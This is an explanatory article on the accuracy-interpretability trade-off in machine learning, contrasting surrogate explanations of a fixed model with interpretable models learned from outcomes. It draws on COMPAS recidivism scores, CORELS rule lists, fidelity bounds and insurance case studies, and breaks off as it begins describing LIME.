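# The accuracy-interpretability trade-off: simplifying a fixed model compared with learning a simple model from noisy data

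## One simple model, two possible targets

In machine learning, the accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the idea that a model people can understand will predict less well than one they cannot. Researchers disagree about how often this trade-off occurs, and part of the disagreement comes from confusing two uses of a simple model. An analyst can fit a simple model to the outputs of an existing complicated model in order to explain it, or fit the simple model directly to real-world outcomes. The fitting procedure may be the same and the resulting models may look alike, but a simple model usually loses more accuracy in the first use than in the second.

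### The vocabulary of prediction

A predictive model is a rule that takes in facts about a case and returns a guess about something not yet known. For example, a rule might guess each evening whether it will rain the next day. The facts it takes in, such as air pressure, humidity and the month, are its inputs, x. The actual result, rain or no rain, is the outcome or label, y. A learning method builds the rule from training data, a record of past days for which both x and y are known. The builder then checks the rule on test data, which are other days not used to build it. If the builder checked it on the training days instead, a rule that had only memorised their quirks would seem very accurate.

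The simplest way to score such a rule is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Its average over many days is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate, so a rule that is wrong on 20% of days has an accuracy of 80%. Both kinds of mistake count the same, whether you carry an umbrella on a dry day or go without one in the rain.

A learning method chooses a rule from a limited set called a model class, such as all decision trees with at most eight leaves. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions ("Is the pressure below this level?"), and its leaves are the end points, each of which gives a prediction. Limiting the number of leaves is one way to keep the tree simple enough for a person to read.

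Outcomes are also noisy. Rain may follow only one of two evenings with identical readings, or an observer may write "dry" when it rained. Both are label noise, meaning randomness in the recorded outcome given the inputs. If rain follows 30% of the evenings with a certain set of readings, the best guess for those evenings is "dry", which will be wrong 30% of the time. No other rule that uses the same readings can improve on it. The error that even the best possible predictor makes is called the irreducible error. It depends on the inputs, because a forecaster who also had a satellite picture might be able to tell which of those evenings will bring rain.

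### COMPAS

Much of the debate about interpretable models has centered on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that American courts and corrections agencies use to judge how likely a person is to offend again. Northpointe, now equivant, first developed it in 1998. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the company built the general recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanor or felony within two years of the assessment. The software computes a raw number and converts it to a score from 1 to 10 by ranking it against a reference group of offenders. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe compares the method to the pricing of car insurance and says that the scales identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. In the terms just introduced,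 Northpointe is acknowledging irreducible error, because people with the same score go on to do different things.

Northpointe's formula for the COMPAS violence score multiplies age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance and vocational or educational problems each by a weight, and adds up the results. The company publishes the formula but keeps the weights as a trade secret, so outsiders call COMPAS a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those that are merely proprietary, and puts COMPAS among the proprietary ones. Experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company released it. COMPAS is therefore a slightly odd stand-in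 for a large neural network, but it too is a fixed model whose outputs outsiders can see and try to match.

Even the number of inputs to COMPAS is in dispute. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a score based on 137 questionnaire variables. When other researchers used the same figure, equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 measure a person's needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Some of the gap seems to come from different ways of counting. For example, Northpointe's guide lists 28 items behind the violence score, which the formula combines into five quantities.

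COMPAS became a standard example because of a public dataset. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later arrests. The file that most researchers use covers 7,214 people. For each person, it includes some inputs, the COMPAS score, and whether the police arrested the person again within two years. An analyst can therefore train a small decision tree to predict either the score or the rearrest.

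Rudin, Wang and Coker point out that the COMPAS scores should contain no noise apart from typing errors, because they are the direct output of a computer program. A new arrest, however, depends on many things that no questionnaire records, including whether anyone catches the offender. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that COMPAS predicted two-year reoffending with 65% accuracy, compared with 62% for lay people who had read short descriptions of the defendants.

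Barenstein (2019) discovered another defect in the outcome data, described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two full years unless they had already reoffended, which left 998 too many recidivists in the file. This raised the two-year recidivism rate from about 36.2% to 45.1%. Barenstein found that the error hardly affects the overall accuracy of COMPAS. But in the corrected data, predicting no re-arrest for everybody would be right 63.8% of the time, nearly as often as COMPAS. A simple model therefore has to do only slightly better than that constant prediction to match COMPAS in this example, at least when accuracy is measured by the 0-1 loss.

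### The two minimisation problems

Let f be COMPAS, reduced to a yes-or-no prediction by counting a medium or high score (5 or above) as "will be re-arrested". Let y be the actual record of re-arrest, and let G be a class of simple models, such as the trees with at most eight leaves. The two tasks are then:

- Matching the fixed model: choose g in G to minimise P(g(x) ≠ f(x)).
- Predicting the outcome: choose g in G to minimise P(g(x) ≠ y).

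P is the probability over people drawn from the population. The two lines differ only in the target, which is f(x) in the first and y in the second. If a defendant has a score of 7 but the police never arrest them again, a tree that predicts "no re-arrest" is wrong by the first line and right by the second. In the matching task, g is a surrogate. Its fidelity is how often it agrees with f, and its accuracy is how often it agrees with y.

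Nobody can compute P exactly, so analysts minimise an average over the cases they have. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write both problems in that form, with the same class of interpretable models and the same error measure. They call one "white box model learning" and the other "surrogate model fitting", and note that in surrogate fitting the error measure becomes a measure of fidelity. Their notation also shows that surrogate fitting needs no outcomes. Anyone who can run the fixed model on new inputs can generate as many training cases as they like, whereas analysts who learn from outcomes have to wait for them.

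Rudin gives an example of the outcome task with COMPAS's own subject matter. An algorithm named CORELS searches through lists of if-then rules for the one that minimises the share of misclassified training cases plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. On the Broward County data the search returned three rules, which predict re-arrest for:

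- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three priors.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its true and false positive rates are similar to COMPAS's, but it is not an explanation of COMPAS because no COMPAS scores were used to build it.

Others have found the same thing with even fewer features. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, report that a linear predictor with two features is "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS, and *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) reports that the number of prior convictions alone appears to account for all of the score's predictive power. equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably tested their two-feature scale on the same sample they used to develop it, rather than on separate test data, though the company had not yet seen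 the data. "Equivalent" here means equally good at predicting arrests, and two equally good models can still disagree about many individual defendants.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues carried out both tasks in *Distill-and-Compare* (2017). They used additive models, in which each input makes its own contribution to the prediction (pairs of inputs can too) and a reader can plot each contribution as a graph. They fitted one such model to the COMPAS scores and another to the re-arrests, using the same people and inputs. The effect of prior offences was very similar in the two models, but the effect of age differed for the youngest defendants. The model of the scores gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while in the model of the outcomes the risk was, if anything, highest at those ages. An auditor therefore needs the model of the scores to see how COMPAS treats teenagers, but a judge who wants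 to know how teenagers behave should use the model of the outcomes.

On the 1-to-10 scale, the surrogates missed the COMPAS score by about two points (this is a root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily). The models trained on outcomes had a 0.73 to 0.75 probability of ranking a randomly chosen re-arrested defendant above a randomly chosen defendant with no new arrest, where guessing would give 0.5. The surrogates' simplicity probably doesn't explain their two-point error, because a random forest, a far more complicated model that averages many trees, missed by just as much. Tan and colleagues conclude that the public data probably lack inputs that COMPAS uses. Even a noiseless score looks noisy to an analyst without those inputs, because two people with the same recorded history can have different scores.

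Simplifying a fixed model f can reduce fidelity only when f lies outside G, the class of simple models. Tan and colleagues checked their method on a known formula for the risk that a person stopped by the New York police is carrying a weapon. The formula adds three points for one circumstance and one point for each of two others. The surrogate recovered those weights exactly because the formula already belonged to G.

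### The contrast as Rudin and her co-authors state it

The best-known statement of the difference between the two tasks is in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021). They hold that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They suggest that other surveys assume one because anyone who approximates a complicated function by a simpler one will "generally lose accuracy", and such approximations are the foundation of explainable AI, which tries to explain black boxes after the fact. The approximations have to be imperfect, they add, since otherwise one would throw away the black box and keep the explanation. Interpretable machine learning can choose from a potentially very large number of about equally good models, which the survey calls the Rashomon set, rather than approximating a known function. One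 should therefore expect to lose accuracy when explaining a black box, but not when building an interpretable model from the start.

Rudin and colleagues concede that accuracy almost always falls as models become sparser, particularly when the models become extremely small, and they do not equate interpretability with sparsity. Their claim does not imply that a tree with two leaves will be as accurate as any other model.

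They also limit its scope in a footnote, which excludes black-box formulas that do not depend on randomness in the data. They write that computing a deterministic function is not machine learning. A program that calculates the date of Easter would be an example. Each year has one right answer, with no noise that formulas could fit differently without losing accuracy, so a shorter formula that gets some years wrong is a worse one. A finished black box is normally a deterministic function too. Once COMPAS exists, it gives one score for each complete set of inputs, so trying to match its scores is much like trying to shorten the Easter calculation.

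The word "accuracy" in the survey's contrast is ambiguous. It could mean agreement with the complicated function, so that the loss is one of fidelity. A small tree fitted to COMPAS will not reproduce all of its scores, but this doesn't show how well the tree predicts arrests. If accuracy instead means agreement with outcomes, the claim is that the tree will predict arrests less well than COMPAS does. That claim needs a separate argument, because some of the tree's departures from COMPAS may involve people about whom COMPAS was wrong. The survey's wording supports both readings. Its remark that a perfect approximation would make the black box redundant concerns agreement with the black box. But the survey also says that building an interpretable model from the start involves no such loss, and since that model has no black box to agree with, its accuracy can only mean agreement with outcomes.

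## What "interpretability" and "explainability" mean

Like "accuracy", the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" are ambiguous. Researchers and standards bodies use them in conflicting ways, and some treat them as synonyms. Whether a claim such as "interpretability reduces accuracy" is true can therefore depend on which meaning is intended.

### Rudin's distinction

For Rudin, a model is interpretable because of its form. Its builder restricts the form so that the model is useful to someone or respects what people already know about the subject. One possible restriction is a limit on the number of rules. Another is monotonicity. For example, the builder of a credit model might insist that the predicted risk never falls as missed payments increase. Rudin and colleagues write the general problem, for a model g, as:

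minimise (average loss of g on the training data) + C × (interpretability penalty of g), subject to an interpretability constraint on g.

The constant C sets how much training accuracy the builder will give up to lower the penalty. In CORELS, this constant is λ and the penalty is the number of rules.

The right restriction depends on the subject. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so for tables of meaningful features Rudin and colleagues usually ask for sparsity, meaning few rules or few non-zero weights. A photograph classifier would be no easier to understand if it used only a few pixels, so for images they accept neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Rudin also treats interpretability as a matter of degree, ranging from models that a person can follow completely to models with one light restriction, such as monotonicity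 in a single variable.

Explainability, in Rudin's sense, starts from an existing black box. Rudin's 2018 paper defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. In the later survey, explanations also include derivatives (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly), measures of each variable's importance, and other statistics.

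Rudin thinks "explanation" is a misleading name for much of this, because one model can reproduce another's outputs while using different inputs. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model can miss part of how the scores vary with age and criminal history, and race can account for some of what it misses because race is correlated with both. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

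This distinction is most useful to people who have not yet chosen a model, because it makes them ask whether they need a black box. It also roughly matches the two minimisation problems, since analysts normally fit an interpretable model to y and a surrogate to f.

### One word for both activities

Other authors use a single word for both activities. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, chose "interpretability", and divided it into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretation, which draws further information from a model after training. Transparency has three levels:

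- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training method, for instance because they can prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

Post hoc interpretations include verbal explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, and lists of similar cases. Lipton points out that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. They give reasons for their decisions afterwards, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision. If a vendor calls a model interpretable, a buyer can ask which of the properties in Lipton's scheme it has.

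Burkart and Huber use "explainability" as the general term for both of their problems, white-box learning and surrogate fitting. They call the white-box model ante hoc, because its builder makes it understandable from the start, and the surrogate post hoc. They also separate global surrogates, which approximate the black box across its whole range of inputs, from local ones, which do so only near a single case. A local surrogate of COMPAS might describe the scores of 20-year-olds with one prior offence but be wrong for everybody else. Their formulas make this usage the most convenient for mathematics. They also report that authors usually say "interpretability" when people can comprehend a whole model, and often say "explainability" when the model itself is incomprehensible, which is close to Rudin's usage.

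Rudin and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that interpretable machine learning is a branch of explainable AI. They trace interpretable machine learning to the expert systems of the 1950s and early decision trees, whereas the term "XAI" dates only from about 2016. This history doesn't determine what the words should mean now. Their stronger objection is that a shared label makes the two look like different ways to reach the same goal, even though someone with a good interpretable model has no black box to explain.

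Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, define the field by its purpose of extracting relevant knowledge about relationships in data. They separate two places where errors can enter. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Suppose a random forest predicts re-arrest badly for teenagers and an analyst describes the forest perfectly. The description has high descriptive accuracy, but it is still a poor guide to re-arrest among teenagers because the forest's predictive accuracy for them is low.

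Restricting a model's form can change both predictive and descriptive accuracy, while a post hoc method cannot change predictive accuracy because it does not alter the model. Murdoch and colleagues add a third criterion, relevancy, meaning that the result gives a particular audience insight into its problem. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) builds on these three criteria but recommends several measures of predictive accuracy instead of a single average.

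Descriptive accuracy is broader than fidelity. A surrogate could agree with a black box on every case in the data and still misrepresent the relationships the black box learned. For example, it might use race where the black box used other inputs.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three terms. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system is available to the people who interact with it, and it answers the question of "what happened". Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, and it answers "how" the system reached a decision. Interpretability is the meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose, and it answers "why" the system reached the decision and what that means to the user.

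This almost reverses Rudin's usage. The three-rule list shows its own mechanism, so it is explainable by NIST's definition. A note telling a judge that a COMPAS score of 8 is high compared with a reference group of offenders would help with interpretability in NIST's sense, without explaining how COMPAS produced the score. NIST's terms are useful for discussing what different users need to know, but they are little help in deciding whether to build a simple model or explain a complicated one. NIST is revising the framework.

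The international standards organisations ISO and IEC adopt "explainability" as the umbrella term in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), which acknowledges "terminological inconsistency" in the field. A system is explainable if a given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. The definition is deliberately broad, to help organisations comply with regulations whichever word the regulators chose.

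A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification also draws a finer distinction between rationales and justifications. A rationale is information on which the system bases its decisions, while a justification is information sufficient to choose a decision, whether or not the system used it. A good surrogate of COMPAS supplies justifications for the scores, but it supplies rationales only if COMPAS uses the same information.

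### Hard cases

A linear model with many features can fail Lipton's standard of simulatability, even though linear models have a reputation for being interpretable. If a model multiplies 10,000 features by 10,000 weights and adds up the results, a person doing one multiplication every five seconds would need about fourteen hours for a single prediction. A compact neural network could be more transparent than such a model.

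A linear model with 10,000 features may still be decomposable, if each feature is meaningful on its own, but individual weights can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Many of the 10,000 features are also likely to be correlated, and Rudin notes that very different linear models can then perform equally well. The additive form is only a light restriction in Rudin's sense, so a linear model can still be hard for people to follow.

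A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves uses only ten tests to make a prediction about any one person, so a defendant could check a single prediction in a minute or two, but hardly anyone could understand the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed to make a prediction.

Suppose a company keeps the three-rule list secret and sells its predictions. Rudin counts proprietary models as black boxes, and Rudin and colleagues describe interpretable machine learning as creating a model that is not a black box. On that definition, the list is not interpretable until the company publishes it, even though publishing it would not change its rules. "Transparency" is a bigger problem because its definitions conflict. The list is transparent in Lipton's sense, because a person could understand its mechanism,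 but not in NIST's sense, because the public cannot see it.

The ISO/IEC draft calls a system a closed box if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box if its workings are unintelligible even to someone who can inspect them. The secret list is only closed, since anyone who saw it could understand it. A large neural network is opaque even when its weights are published.

This difference affects what we can conclude from COMPAS. If Rudin is right that COMPAS is closed but not opaque, then COMPAS and the three-rule list that matches its accuracy are both fairly simple models, one secret and one public. Their tie is good evidence that courts do not need a secret model to get this level of accuracy, but poor evidence that simple models can be as accurate as complicated ones. Testing that requires comparing simple models with models such as random forests and neural networks.

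A different puzzle arises when one function has two written forms. Let a be 1 for a person with more than three prior offences and 0 for anyone else, and let b be 1 for a person under 21 and 0 for anyone else. A tree with three leaves predicts re-arrest if a is 1. If a is 0, it predicts re-arrest when b is 1 and no re-arrest when b is 0. A small neural network can compute the same thing with two hidden units:

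max(0, a + b) − max(0, a + b − 1)

The result is 0 when a and b are both 0, and 1 in the other three cases, so the network gives the same output as the tree for every person. A programmer could add thousands of units whose effects cancel out. Nobody could read the enlarged network, but the tree would still have 100% fidelity to it.

Interpretability depends on how a model is written, while accuracy depends on the function it computes, because different written forms of the same function make the same predictions. Rudin remarks that if an explanation were completely faithful, the original model would itself be interpretable. It seems better to say the original would have an interpretable equivalent. Mathematically, a function belongs to the simple class G if at least one way of writing it is simple enough, even if nobody has found that way yet. Finding it can be hard, and so can checking that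 it matches the original, because the number of possible input combinations grows from four with two yes-or-no inputs to more than a billion with thirty.

Finally, suppose a court fits a small decision tree to the COMPAS scores, then cancels its COMPAS licence and uses the tree instead. While COMPAS made the predictions, the tree was an explanation of COMPAS, and its mistakes were disagreements with it. Once the same tree makes the predictions, it is an interpretable model because of its form, and the mistakes that matter are wrong predictions of re-arrest.

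Burkart and Huber treat fitting a surrogate and learning an interpretable model as mutually exclusive, and they assume that the black box still makes the predictions when there is a surrogate. The court's tree fits neither description, because its builder fitted it to f but the court uses it to predict y. Rudin's two terms usually cover both what an analyst trained a model to match and what people use it for, but they cannot do so here, so the two questions have to be asked separately.

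### Mechanistic interpretability

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. They can often read every weight in the network, but they can't understand it just by reading a list of millions of numbers.

Despite its name, mechanistic interpretability counts as explanation in Rudin's sense, because it starts from an already trained network and puts no restriction on the network's form. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also treat it as a way of explaining opaque systems. They argue that much explainable-AI research follows a divide-and-conquer strategy and fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know for safety. They propose mechanistic interpretability as a remedy.

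Research into what one group of units in a network does fits some definitions awkwardly. Rudin's 2018 definition requires a separate model that replicates most of the network's behaviour, which this research does not produce. The broader list in the later survey can include such a finding. In Lipton's scheme, the work is post hoc in its timing, but it addresses how the model works, a question he assigns to transparency.

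The awkwardness reflects a real difference between mechanistic accounts and surrogates. A mechanistic account describes the inside of the network, so it can be false even if it predicts every output correctly. If it is true, it can supply what the ISO/IEC draft calls rationales, which matching outputs cannot establish.

Some work makes networks understandable as they are built, rather than post hoc. Rudin and colleagues count "disentangled" networks as interpretable models. Their builders add a restriction that keeps different concepts apart inside the network, which helps determine which network they get. Mechanistic work on a finished network, including a language model, doesn't affect which network was learned. But if researchers ever understood a network so completely that they could write it out as a short program, they could use the program instead, as with the tree and its equivalent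 network.

### Are the terms too vague to use?

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property such as sparsity captures it. Krishnan adds that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and would do better to discuss those ends directly. For example, an auditor needs only the COMPAS scores and arrest records to compare how often the tool wrongly rates black and white defendants as high-risk.

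*Philosophy of science at sea* (2022) notes that "interpretability" has specific connotations in computer science, which may not match its meaning in ordinary language or philosophy. But somebody has to specify the technical meaning, and Lipton complains that many authors simply declare their models interpretable.

Krishnan's objection has some force against the sweeping claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy. Rudin and colleagues ask for a short list of rules for tabular data. For photographs, they accept a neural network that points to similar pictures, and they report that interpretable models perform competitively in both settings. They have a good reason to vary the standard, since sparsity in pixels doesn't make a model easier to understand. But a critic could reply that they relaxed it exactly where a strict standard would have reduced accuracy. Anyone who tests the claim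 should state the restriction on the model before measuring its accuracy, because otherwise the claim becomes very hard to refute.

The objection weakens the contrast between the two tasks much less. The probabilities P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) and P(g(x) ≠ y) do not involve the concept of interpretability. Once an analyst has defined G as the trees with at most eight leaves, each probability has a definite minimum, or at least a definite lower limit, whether or not anyone agrees that eight leaves are readable. Vagueness about interpretability therefore affects the reasons for choosing G, but not how low either probability can be within it.

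From here on, the main terms have these meanings:

- An interpretable model has a restricted form, so that people who can see it can follow how it reaches its predictions. A secret model can be interpretable.
- A post hoc explanation is an account of a fixed model that somebody produces after training by a separate method. Surrogates are one kind, and the findings of mechanistic interpretability are another.
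- Explainability, as in Rudin's work, means the possibility of giving a post hoc explanation. It is not an umbrella term.
- Transparency means disclosure, as it does for NIST.

"Accuracy" by itself still refers only to real outcomes, and so excludes the descriptive accuracy of Murdoch and colleagues.

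## Matching a fixed model: why fidelity falls as the surrogate gets simpler

An analyst can generate as many training cases as needed from a fixed model, normally without noise. If a surrogate that uses all the same inputs still doesn't match the model after training on plenty of data, either the fitting method has failed to find a better surrogate of the same form or that form is too simple. How much fidelity falls as the surrogate gets simpler depends on the model, the form of the surrogate and the range of inputs it has to cover.

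### Measures of fidelity

For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure is the agreement rate, P(g(x) = f(x)), which ignores the size of the gap between the predicted probabilities. With a 50% cutoff, if f gives a defendant a 90% probability of re-arrest and g gives 60%, they agree because both predict re-arrest. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, they disagree, even though the difference is too small to matter to most people.

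When f produces scores, analysts often use R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(g(x) − f(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

Here m is the mean of f's scores, and the sums run over the test cases. A perfect surrogate gets 1, one that always outputs m gets 0, and anything worse gets a negative number. Because R² compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of f's scores, it can mislead when that spread is small. If all of f's scores lie between 0.30 and 0.32, a surrogate that is always within 0.02 of f can still have a negative R². The root-mean-square error avoids this problem because it is in the same units as the score.

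For probabilities there is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the average over cases of:

f ln(f/g) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − g))

It is zero only when the two probabilities are always equal. It is about 0.23 for the pair 90% and 60% and less than 0.001 for 51% and 49%, so it ranks the two cases in the opposite order from the agreement rate.

These measures are all averages, so they can hide a bad error about one person. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) therefore separates the expected error from the worst-case error, which is the largest disagreement on any possible input. The expected error never exceeds the worst-case error. For yes-or-no predictions, the worst-case error is a harsh standard because a single disagreement on any input raises it to its maximum.

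### The fidelity ceiling

The best fidelity available within a class G of simple models is the maximum of P(g(x) = f(x)) over all g in G. For a fixed f, this maximum does not depend on the training data. Running f on more inputs helps the analyst find the best member of the class, which reduces the estimation error but does not change the approximation error.

Suppose we rank defendants from 0 to 1 by age, a, and by number of prior offences, b, and assume for simplicity that every combination of ranks is equally common. The model f predicts re-arrest whenever b is greater than a, so the boundary between its two predictions is the diagonal of a square plot of a against b. An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, such as whether a is above 0.4, so its cuts are horizontal or vertical and its leaves are rectangles. With one cut, at b = 0.5, the tree disagrees with f in two triangles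 that each cover an eighth of the square, so it matches f 75% of the time.

The best possible agreement for a tree with L leaves is 1 − 1/(2L). If the diagonal runs through a leaf for a horizontal distance d, the leaf contains a d-by-d square that the diagonal cuts in half. Whatever the leaf predicts, it is wrong on an area of at least d²/2. The distances add up to 1 over all the leaves, and the total error is smallest when they are equal, at 1/L each. The error is then L × (1/L)²/2, or 1/(2L). A tree whose cuts form an even staircase along the diagonal achieves this minimum.

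| Leaves | Best possible agreement with f |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 87.5% |
| 8 | 93.75% |
| 16 | 96.9% |
| 50 | 99% |
| 500 | 99.9% |

An analyst who ran f on a billion defendants would know precisely where the diagonal lies, but an eight-leaf tree would still disagree with f about one defendant in sixteen. No finite tree reaches 100% fidelity, yet a linear rule with two weights, which predicts re-arrest if b − a is above zero, matches f perfectly. The ceiling on fidelity therefore depends on both f and G, and f is not complicated in any absolute sense.

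Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied this problem in general. They take a fixed yes-or-no classifier and a set of simple questions from which to build trees, and measure a tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of questions it can ask about one case. If the set of questions is itself simple (technically, if it has bounded VC dimension), they prove that exactly one of three things is true:

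- For some populations, no tree comes arbitrarily close to the classifier, however deep it is.
- Some tree always comes as close as one likes, but no limit on the depth, given the desired agreement, works for every population.
- A single maximum depth is enough for every population and every level of agreement.

One example is a classifier that predicts "yes" inside a ball. If every question in a tree must be about the same coordinate, the tree cannot distinguish points that differ only in the others, so the error stays high for some populations. If the questions can be about which side of any plane a point lies on, trees can approximate the ball, but they probably need more and more questions as the population concentrates closer to the ball's surface. If there is an empty gap around the ball, the surface of a polyhedron with a fixed number of faces fits inside the gap, so one tree matches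 the classifier on every point outside the gap.

The diagonal is an example of the second case. Fifty leaves give 99% agreement when all combinations of ranks are equally common, but a population made up of people just above and just below the diagonal would need far more. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that there is no case between the second and the third. If some depth limit that depends only on the desired agreement works for all populations, then a constant limit does too. That limit may still be too large to be useful, since a tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves. Bressan and colleagues do not address how hard it would be to find the tree.

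Rao asks the same question without choosing a form for the surrogate. He measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any function simpler than f must differ from f on some input. A function that agreed with f everywhere would be f, and so would have the same complexity. This result is nearly true by definition, and by itself it does not show how large the disagreement must be. It also concerns the shortest program equivalent to f, so it does not rule out an exact and much shorter rewriting of a needlessly large neural network, although a short program is not always readable.

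Rao's bounds for smooth functions are more informative. For functions whose output cannot change faster than a set rate, the complexity a surrogate needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but for a fixed number of inputs it grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. For example, a surrogate that divides each input's range into ten pieces and assigns one value to each combination needs 100 values for two inputs and ten billion for ten. This growth does not occur when a model uses few of its inputs or combines them in a regular way, so the bound describes the hardest functions and does not predict the complexity needed to match a typical credit model.

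*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) includes a related bound for systems whose outputs are partly random. If such a system reproduces the true output distribution exactly, a completely faithful explanation of it must be at least as long as the shortest description of that distribution. The paper calls this the naive method because it gives no clear relation between an explanation's length and how well the system predicts.

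### Building a global surrogate

One of the first methods for building a global surrogate was TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1995 to turn trained neural networks into decision trees. TREPAN starts with a single leaf and repeatedly splits the leaf with the most potential to increase fidelity. It scores each leaf by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases where the leaf's prediction disagrees with the network's. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because every split divides the remaining cases. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases that satisfy the conditions leading to a leaf and labeling them with the network. It stops when the tree reaches a size limit.

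The modern method is much the same. An analyst chooses a set of inputs, which need not be f's training inputs, runs f on them, fits a tree or an additive model g to the outputs, and measures fidelity on fresh inputs. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the fitting step as minimising L(g, f) + λR(g), where L measures g's disagreement with f and R measures g's complexity. CORELS also minimises a loss plus a complexity penalty, but its loss measures error on outcomes.

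The fitted surrogate may be less faithful than the best one in its class. Most tree-growing methods are greedy. They choose the best first cut and never move it. In the diagonal example, a greedy method cuts first in the middle and reaches 81.25% agreement with three leaves. The best three-leaf tree cuts at one third and two thirds and reaches 83.3%. Vidal and Ferry note that exact solvers for learning optimal trees from outcomes would also work for surrogates if the analyst replaced the recorded labels with the model's outputs. Poor fidelity in an experiment therefore does not prove that the class contains nothing better. In distillation, too, some students fail to match teachers that they could in principle copy.

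Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, measured this loss of fidelity on six real motor insurance portfolios, which had 67,856 to 677,925 policyholders and 4 to 19 features. For each portfolio, they trained a gradient boosting machine, which adds up hundreds or thousands of small trees, to predict how many claims a policyholder would make. They then fitted two simple surrogates to its predictions, a linear model and a decision tree with a depth of at most four and therefore at most 16 leaves.

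The tree's R² ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 and averaged 0.78. The linear model averaged 0.75 but varied much more, from 0.95 on a Norwegian portfolio with four features to 0.30 on a French one. That French portfolio was the largest of the six, and on the smallest the linear model reached 0.89. These results are consistent with the surrogate's form, rather than a shortage of data, limiting fidelity. Henckaerts and colleagues explain the differences between the two surrogates by noting that a tree focuses on interactions between features, while a linear model captures their separate effects.

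The paper's own method, maidrr, did better. It computes how the black box's average prediction changes with each feature, merges values of the feature that have similar effects (into at most 15 groups), does the same for important pairs of features, and fits a generalised linear model with the groups as inputs. This model had an average R² of 0.90 and beat both other surrogates on five of the six portfolios, even though maidrr fits it to the actual claims, y, while the tree and the linear model learned from the predictions of the black box, f. The most likely reason is that maidrr's grouped features let it represent curves and interactions that the other two cannot, which made up for the less direct target.

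The three surrogates also predicted claims less well than the black box. Their Poisson deviance, a measure of error for counts, was higher by an average of 0.64% for the maidrr model, 1.97% for the tree and 4.79% for the linear model.

A surrogate can match the black box closely on average and still give a very different prediction for an individual policyholder. On a Belgian portfolio, the maidrr model had a fidelity R² of 0.94. For an invented high-risk driver in that portfolio, the black box predicted 0.28 claims a year and the maidrr model predicted 0.39, which would raise the technical price by more than a third.

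### Local surrogates and coverage

An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan may not care how the bank's model treats everyone else. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains one prediction at a time by fitting a surrogate only near the case in question. For a table of data, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, describe the steps roughly as follows:

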